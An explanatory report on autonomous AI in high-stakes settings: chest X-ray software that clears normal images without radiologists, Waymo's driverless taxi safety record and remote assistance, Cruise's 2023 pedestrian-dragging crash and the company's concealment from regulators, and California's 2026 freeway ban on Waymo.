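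The radiologists' original reports had missed 158 of the abnormal images, a sensitivity of 87.2 percent. When the researchers set the software to miss the same number, 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. According to Plesner, this is because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation, which the software has no information about. Software that reports by itself therefore has to miss fewer abnormal images than a radiologist to be as safe. In this study, the software's rate of critical misses was no higher than the radiologists' once its sensitivity reached 95.4 percent.

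### Evidence from hospitals and screening centres

An earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, published by Plesner, Müller and colleagues in 2023, tested software on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, identifies the software as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of these, or 99.1 percent, and all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3 percent for abnormal images and 93.5 percent for critical ones. This comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, because the researchers classified the reports by their text, and a radiologist may leave out an abnormality that is trivial or already known.

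ChestLink correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal images (28 percent), but these were only 7.8 percent of all the images, so the saving in work would have been modest. It also cleared 10 abnormal images, so 1 in 13 of its "normal" results was wrong by the researchers' strict standard. The error rate among cleared images was this high, despite the program's 99 percent sensitivity, because most patients at these hospitals had something abnormal on their X-rays.

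In places where most people are healthy, the error rate among cleared images is much lower. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of several programs. The rates below follow from their counts for five of these studies:

| Setting | Images | Abnormal | Sensitivity | Cleared | Wrong "normal" results |
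|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 61% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 1 in 20 |
| South Korean health screening | 5,887 | 11% | 97.2% | 42.9% | 1 in 140 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Indian health systems | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian program missed a third of the abnormal images, yet only 1 in 1,000 of its "normal" results was wrong, because almost everyone was healthy. A hospital needs to know the software's sensitivity, the error rate among the images it clears, and what it missed. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024) covered 14,057 outpatients. The software correctly cleared about a fifth of the images, and it missed significant findings in 0.06 percent of cases and no critical ones.

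Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. They report that, on average across the studies, the software had a sensitivity of 97.8 percent and cleared 42.3 percent of images. The average for cleared images means little, because it gives a set of 810 images the same weight as one of 1.3 million.

The review relies heavily on a Moscow study by several of the same researchers, in which software sorted 575,549 screening X-rays as they came in. The software cleared 54.8 percent of them and missed 290 abnormal images. The study reports no false alarms, but the software is unlikely to have flagged about 260,000 images without one mistake. The researchers may have counted every flagged image as abnormal, which would also explain why 45 percent of the images were recorded as abnormal when the review gives 1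 to 20 percent as the usual range.

*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compares programs on data from several countries. It concludes that its results do not support using current systems interchangeably to rule out disease on their own. It calls for studies of whether a threshold chosen in one hospital still works in another.

### Where it runs without a radiologist

The clearest examples of use without a radiologist are two public clinics in Lithuania. At the Šeškinė clinic, ChestLink clears about 80 percent of the X-rays from occupational health checks, according to Oxipit, and the examining doctor can proceed immediately. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* reports that in Kaunas, people who need a health certificate for a job, a driving licence or a trip abroad go home at once if the software finds their X-ray normal. Both accounts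 come from Oxipit, which sells ChestLink, and quote the heads of the departments, but neither gives the number of abnormal X-rays that the software missed.

At Šeškinė, payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. But the examining doctor may act before the radiologist signs, so the software is unsupervised when it reports an image as normal.

Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025) write in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* that completely autonomous AI systems have not been used so far. This is true of software that reports every image, since ChestLink and its rivals leave abnormal images to radiologists. But the Lithuanian clinics are an exception if "autonomous" means that a patient can go home on the software's reading alone. Ungureanu and colleagues searched for papers on the law of AI in radiology, which would be unlikely to cover routine health checks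 in Kaunas.

Other hospitals have bought the software but still have physicians review its results. The hospital in Leiden tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could clear 15 to 20 percent of them as normal, but a physician still validates each result. Oxipit attributes this to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act. In June 2025, the Vestre Viken hospital trust in Norway announced a pilot in which ChestLink writes preliminary reports for radiologists. The trust hopes to drop the radiologists' review once it has shown that the software is safe.

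The Indian program in the table is also not fully independent. *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (2025) describes its use in 17 health systems, where radiologists accept or reject each of its findings.

Nash and colleagues explain that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in Britain because medical radiation regulations require a human to sign the report. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), an NHS hospital, introduced a chest X-ray program in August that can identify up to 124 findings, but only as decision support. In the United States, the head of New York's public hospitals said in April 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

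The approach is also spreading to breast screening. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that a product called Vara received European certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms without a radiologist's direct review. The certificate covers 32 countries but isn't evidence that any clinic uses Vara this way yet.

### Radiologists' objections

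Many radiologists oppose autonomous reporting. At the RSNA's 2025 meeting, Warren Gefter argued that current AI isn't accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to read chest X-rays alone, and Saurabh Jha argued the other side. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4 percent of respondents agreed with Gefter, RSNA reports. Jha compared the software to the machines that count white blood cells. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* quotes him as saying that no pathologist checks their counts.

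There is no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray, which weakens the comparison with cell counts, because a cell count has a correct value. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal X-ray may look different in a young, healthy person and in an old one with chronic lung disease. The choice of definition can change the results considerably. In a Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, the software classed 314 of 1,670 images as normal at a cautious setting, but only 254 were normal by the researchers' standard. Some of the other 60 may have shown nothing worse than an old scar. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals use such software.

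Ordinary trials contain too few rare findings to measure reliably how often the software misses them. If a trial includes 20 images of an unusual tumour and the software flags them all, its true miss rate for that tumour could still be as high as one in seven. A strict threshold helps only if the tumour raises at least one of the software's scores.

Performance can also get worse after installation, for example when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts serving different patients. As with the eye test, missed cases may go unnoticed unless specialists reread some of the cleared images. Nash and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample.

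Such audits would help less where the software is safest. Suppose a clinic clears 1,000 images a month and a radiologist rereads 50 of them. The audit would find about four mistakes a month at the Danish error rate, but only about one every two years at the Emirati rate. Even if mistakes then became ten times as common, it would find only one every two or three months. A small clinic would have to pool its results with others or reread many more images. The Moscow researchers propose having two independent programs read each image and sending it to a radiologist if either flags it as doubtful. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that both programs make.

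A correct "normal" report can also leave a patient without a further test they need. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the referral might recommend one. With an automatic report, the referring doctor has to realise that a clear X-ray doesn't rule out cancer.

The main argument for accepting these risks is the shortage of radiologists. Britain has about 30 percent too few, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Tumours go undetected while X-rays wait to be read, so a program that makes a few mistakes could still do good if it shortens the wait for other patients. This depends on whether it saves radiologists time. The images left to them would be harder on average, and Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely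 see normal X-rays may become less sure how to recognise them. They suggest giving radiologists some normal images to read, which would use up part of the time saved.

Experience with other software suggests that AI doesn't always save radiologists time. Vestre Viken, the Norwegian trust that is now testing ChestLink, began introducing AI in radiology in 2020 and adopted a program called BoneView. After five years, patients moved through the hospital more smoothly, but the radiologists had no more time than before, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*.

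## Waymo's driverless taxis and their crash record

Software that reads X-rays can leave a doubtful image for a radiologist, but a driverless taxi has to do something at every moment, and even stopping can cause a crash. The most detailed record of how such a system performs comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and elsewhere. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

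In February 2026, Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The service has grown since. State data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) show about 357,000 rides a week in September in California alone. By the end of June, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas on Waymo's Safety Impact page. At February's pace, that total would reach about 360 million by early December.

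### How the taxi drives

A Waymo taxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its software combines their signals to locate the cars, people and obstacles around it, and compares the scene with a detailed map. It then predicts where each road user could go over the next few seconds. A cyclist ahead might continue straight or turn left, so the software has to allow for both. Finally, the software chooses a path and a speed that fit these predictions, the traffic rules and the route. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

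Waymo's taxis drive only within their operational design domain, which covers mapped areas of particular cities and can grow or shrink. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that Waymo suspended all freeway driving in 2026 after California banned its taxis from freeways. Snow has so far played almost no part in the crash record, though the company's new taxi, the Ojai, is better equipped for it.

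If the taxi detects a collision or loses its connection to the company, it should pull over somewhere safe without waiting for a person to confirm. This stopped state is called a minimal risk condition. It is less risky than driving on, but another car can still hit the stopped taxi, and a taxi that stops in a traffic lane can hold up a fire engine.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). The car initiates contact by sending a question to a pool of staff when it meets an ambiguous situation. An available agent with the right training answers, then returns to the pool. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is empty or clean. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits and, according to Waymo, resolves most questions before the agent replies. It can also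 reject or delay the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits to take a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that path.

Agents can't steer, brake or accelerate. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, though, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had done this outside training.

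About 70 agents are on duty at any time, roughly half in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff handle collisions, talk to the police or arrange towing. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the Philippines. Agents take several seconds to answer because they also have to look at the scene and think.

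Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request human help. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all of them refused to say, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said only that requests per mile have fallen and that the raw number isn't material. Even if requests are frequent, the taxis are unsupervised, because Waymo has too few agents to watch them all. Its taxis drive four million miles a week, or about 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If they average 20 miles an hour, there are 17 moving taxis per agent.

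The person advises and the machine decides, so the arrangement is, in a way, a decision aid in reverse. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and agreed that it was remote assistance rather than remote driving.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo taxi passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Markey's office takes this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from such agents. That seems fair, since the car should notice a school bus's stop sign for itself.

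### The crash comparisons

Much of the peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own staff. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police, than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types.

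The Safety Impact page applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. It counts crashes regardless of fault and estimates how many the average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85 to −99% |
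| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77 to −85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79 to −85% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −84 to −97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74 to −94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63 to −92% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | −94 to −98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36 to −58% |

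(The counts in the top three rows follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts, so they allow for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.)

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Waymo puts a crash in this category only after it receives a police report, and lists it as "unknown" until then. Two more such crashes would reduce the difference from 95 to 91 percent, which would still be large. The results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, for example, but human drivers would have had only about two there over the same distance.

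Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement and account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In these crashes, another driver usually runs into the taxi. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or opened an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place.

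In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into a Waymo taxi. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), both drivers said the taxi had stopped for no apparent reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian. The police cited the rear driver for following too closely. The citation was probably legally correct, but a taxi that brakes unexpectedly can still contribute to a crash.

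The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas. Per mile, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent) and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Its rate for all crashes was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher.

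Insurance claims can be used to check Waymo's safety without relying on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re worked together on two studies of third-party liability claims, so the studies are only partly independent. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human-driven cars and no injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent in a comparison with the newest human-driven cars, so the better brakes and sensors in newer cars seem to explain little of the difference.

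Waymo's record does not show that driverless taxis are safe in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human Uber drivers, while the rate for its rival Cruise was much higher.

### Why the human benchmark matters so much

American companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until June 2025 they had to report even the most trivial contact. Human drivers fail to report about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of those with injuries. Directly comparing Waymo's reported crashes with those of human drivers would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is.

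Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate to include unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead adjusted the crash count for automated cars. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes of driverless and test cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its door. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent. This method takes judgement, since many descriptions are vague and companies had redacted parts of most of them, but it avoids guessing how many crashes people don't report.

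The two approaches produce very different human benchmarks. These are the rates of injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS | Waymo taxis to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost the whole gap between its benchmark and the IIHS figure. It can't explain the gap in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is five times the IIHS figure. Most of that gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts where its taxis drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Weighting by location is sensible in principle, but the 90 percent reduction in injury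 crashes that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on it. Against the IIHS figure, the reduction would be 47 percent in San Francisco, and 55 percent instead of 82 percent for all areas together.

Those lower figures probably understate Waymo's safety, because its own count includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police. The taxis seem to have clearly fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, but the exact percentage is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

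The crash record is also hard to interpret because the software changed during the period it covers. Waymo pools all versions because smaller samples would have less statistical power, and about a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. A bad update could easily go unnoticed in the total. If one version doubled the rate of injury crashes for a month, it would add about 12 crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 percent.

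Many of the taxis are also empty, so they have fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was inside in 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes that a person might have reported. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If the same were true everywhere, Waymo's injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about twice the published rate, though still 64 percent below its human benchmark. Counting only miles with a passenger is a stricter test, and it suits a comparison with private cars better than one with human-driven taxis, which also drive around empty.

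The number of crashes alone is a poor measure of how safe Waymo's taxis are. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also had many more taxis there in 2025. The taxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes Waymo had reported for 2026 by early October.

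### Harms that no crash count includes

The taxi that passed the school bus broke the law and could have killed a child, but crash statistics omit the event because the taxi hit nothing. They would also omit the death of a patient who might have lived if a stopped taxi hadn't delayed the ambulance. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, records disruption of emergency services and traffic in San Francisco and Dallas. It also mentions injuries to test drivers from sudden braking.

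A fleet can also fail all at once. Waymo's taxis blocked traffic across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and again on 4 July 2026. Guillaud (2026) writes in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* that in July, fireworks confused the cars and the traffic jams drained their batteries, which made the jams worse. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then urged Congress to regulate the taxis. Thousands of human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Stopping is usually the safest choice for one confused taxi, but hundreds stopping at once can block traffic across a city, and crashes per mile don't measure that.

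### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. If its taxis killed people at the human rate of *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. Driving 3/*r* miles without a death would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is about 270 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

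The American traffic death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014 and was 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo's letter gives a round figure of 40,000 deaths a year. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces the distance to 240 million miles.

But by early October 2026, Waymo's taxis had been involved in three fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver ran into an empty taxi standing in traffic, in a collision that involved at least five other vehicles. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona was thrown into the road after hitting a taxi that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a taxi.

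None of these crashes seems to have been Waymo's fault, but leaving them out would bias the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

With each death, the 3 in the formula has to increase. It becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.1 per 100 million | At 1.25 | At 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 240 million | 136 million |
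| 1 | 431 million | 380 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 504 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 620 million | 352 million |

The last column is the fairest to Waymo. The national rate counts deaths on all roads, including freeways, while a taxi company's record counts the fatal crashes its vehicles were involved in. A fatal crash often involves two or more vehicles, so vehicle involvements are more common than deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in the four areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

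By that measure, Waymo needs 352 million miles, and it had probably driven about 360 million by early December. So it may just have passed the test, if the mileage estimate is right and there has been no further fatal crash. A fourth such crash would raise the requirement to about 415 million miles. Measured against the national death rate, Waymo still needs many more miles.

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78 percent chance of at least one death in its first 270 million miles, so passing with no deaths would have been partly luck. Adding up the miles is also a problem because they come from many versions of the software, and a new version that drives very differently would need its own record.

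To get evidence sooner, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about common kinds of fatal crash, such as those caused by speeding, but they can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

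### How safe is safe enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues that being safer than a human on average isn't enough. If driverless taxis saved many passengers but killed more pedestrians, total deaths might fall while risk shifted to people who had never chosen to ride in one. Koopman also holds that a good average doesn't excuse careless driving. A person with a clean record who drives past a stopped school bus still gets a ticket, and it would be odd to hold a company to a lower standard when the same fault may be in every one of its cars.

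The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average driver's crash record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a person could. Waymo accepted much of this in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), where it aims to compare its software with a driver who is behaving safely. It now also uses a model of a driver who is sober and has "eyes on the conflict". But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated and compared with Waymo's.

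The evidence so far favours Waymo on the transfer of risk, since its figures show large reductions in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The IIHS data can't confirm the reduction for cyclists, because they include only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high as that of human drivers. Koopman's point about careless driving is harder to answer, because the school bus incident is the kind of failure Koopman describes.

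The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much better ones. In the study's model, releasing the cars early prevented more harm. If Waymo's fleet stopped for a year and people drove the same four million miles a week themselves, a rough calculation gives about 640 more injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, or about 170 by the IIHS figures. Both numbers are too high, because the total includes miles the taxis travel empty, which people would not need to drive.

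This is a good argument against keeping the taxis off the road until they are perfect, but a weaker one against rules, because a company can correct how its cars behave around school buses while they keep carrying passengers. Releasing driverless cars early can also delay their adoption. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a woman whom another car had thrown into its path.

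The reply also assumes that someone has measured the average. This is possible for Waymo because the company publishes its driverless mileage, though no federal rule requires it to. The IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, thinks current data collection is too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion.

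## How California stopped Cruise in 2023 and restricted Waymo in 2026

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's taxis from every freeway in the state. It did so despite their low crash rate, because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction. In 2023 the DMV had suspended all driverless permits held by Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

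### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and came to a stop. It then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

After the collision, the Cruise car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop, because its software had misinterpreted what happened. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the firm's report. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that hit her, and had the car's own position wrong. Outsiders can't fully check the details because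 the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024).

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, reject Cruise's attempt to portray the crash as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. They think the car could perhaps have avoided the first impact by driving more defensively, but their main objection is that it moved again before locating the injured woman. Their argument is better than Cruise's because, although pedestrians rarely land in front of a car after another car has hit them, a car can hit a pedestrian in many more ordinary ways, and each time it has to locate the person before it moves again.

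No remote assistant could have prevented the dragging, because an assistant needs several seconds just to take in the scene. The car would have covered the 20 feet in under two seconds at the top speed it reached during the dragging, and in under four at half that speed.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise's staff met DMV officials the morning after the crash but, as Cruise acknowledged in a later statement, did not disclose that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. This omission was one of the DMV's reasons for suspending the company's permits on 24 October.

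Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. According to Electrek (2024), the firm reported that Cruise had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, but internet problems let only part of it through. Cruise's staff could still have described the dragging, even if a bad connection explains the missing footage. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that GM blamed poor leadership and that the law firm found executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators.

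Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives, cancelled its expansion and laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Several state and federal agencies, including the Department of Justice, investigated the company. In January 2024, Cruise offered to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services (Cruise, 2024). That November, it admitted filing a false report with federal regulators that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. GM stopped funding the taxi business that December.

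### Waymo's taxis in closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In Phoenix, one taxi on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its taxis received information about closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

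Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told reporters that the taxi sped up past construction signs and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He had posted online about feeling "utterly helpless" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

Waymo halted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to taxis that entered construction zones. Every car had the update by 29 June, and public freeway rides resumed in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*).

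The update did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three taxis drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a taxi on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how the taxi drove briefly onto the shoulder and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

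Waymo responded on 6 November with changes meant to keep its taxis out of closed lanes. Three days later, three more taxis entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November.

The DMV imposed its ban on 11 November by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit. The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides. The agency called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the taxis kept entering construction zones with workers and equipment present, despite the corrections made after May. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* that the ban will last until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

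California's order applies only in that state, but on the same day Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Its taxis still give more than half a million rides a week on other roads. At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem and had not resumed freeway rides.

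### One fault in every car

Construction zones are one of several problems that Waymo has had to correct across its fleet. The dates in this table come from its recall filings and from press reports about them:

| Fault | Vehicles recalled | First known case | Temporary limits | Software fix on every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 17 November 2025 |
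| Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Still in development in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | From April, and again from 19 May | 29 June 2026 |
| Ignoring a police hand signal | 4,488 | May 2026 | None reported | 6 November 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | 6, 10 and 11 November | None by 30 November |

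A software update spread the school bus fault to Waymo's taxis. The software already had a feature to keep the taxis out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a taxi with the new version would stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop sign out, because the software classified the taxi as possibly blocking the bus. The two functions made sense separately, but together they created a risk that a taxi would kill a child.

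The hand-signal fault occurred after a police officer directing traffic signalled a taxi to stop. The taxi stopped, but cars crossing the junction then hid the officer from view. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* explains that the software did not keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight, so when the road ahead looked clear, the taxi set off and collided with another vehicle.

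When a person drives past a stopped school bus, the police can issue a ticket, and a court may eventually take away the person's licence. Police issued 12 citations over Waymo's school bus fault, the last dated 14 November, when Waymo was still rolling out the fix to its fleet. But tickets don't change the software, so to stop a driverless car from repeating a mistake, a regulator has to withdraw the company's permit, get the software changed or restrict where and when the cars may drive.

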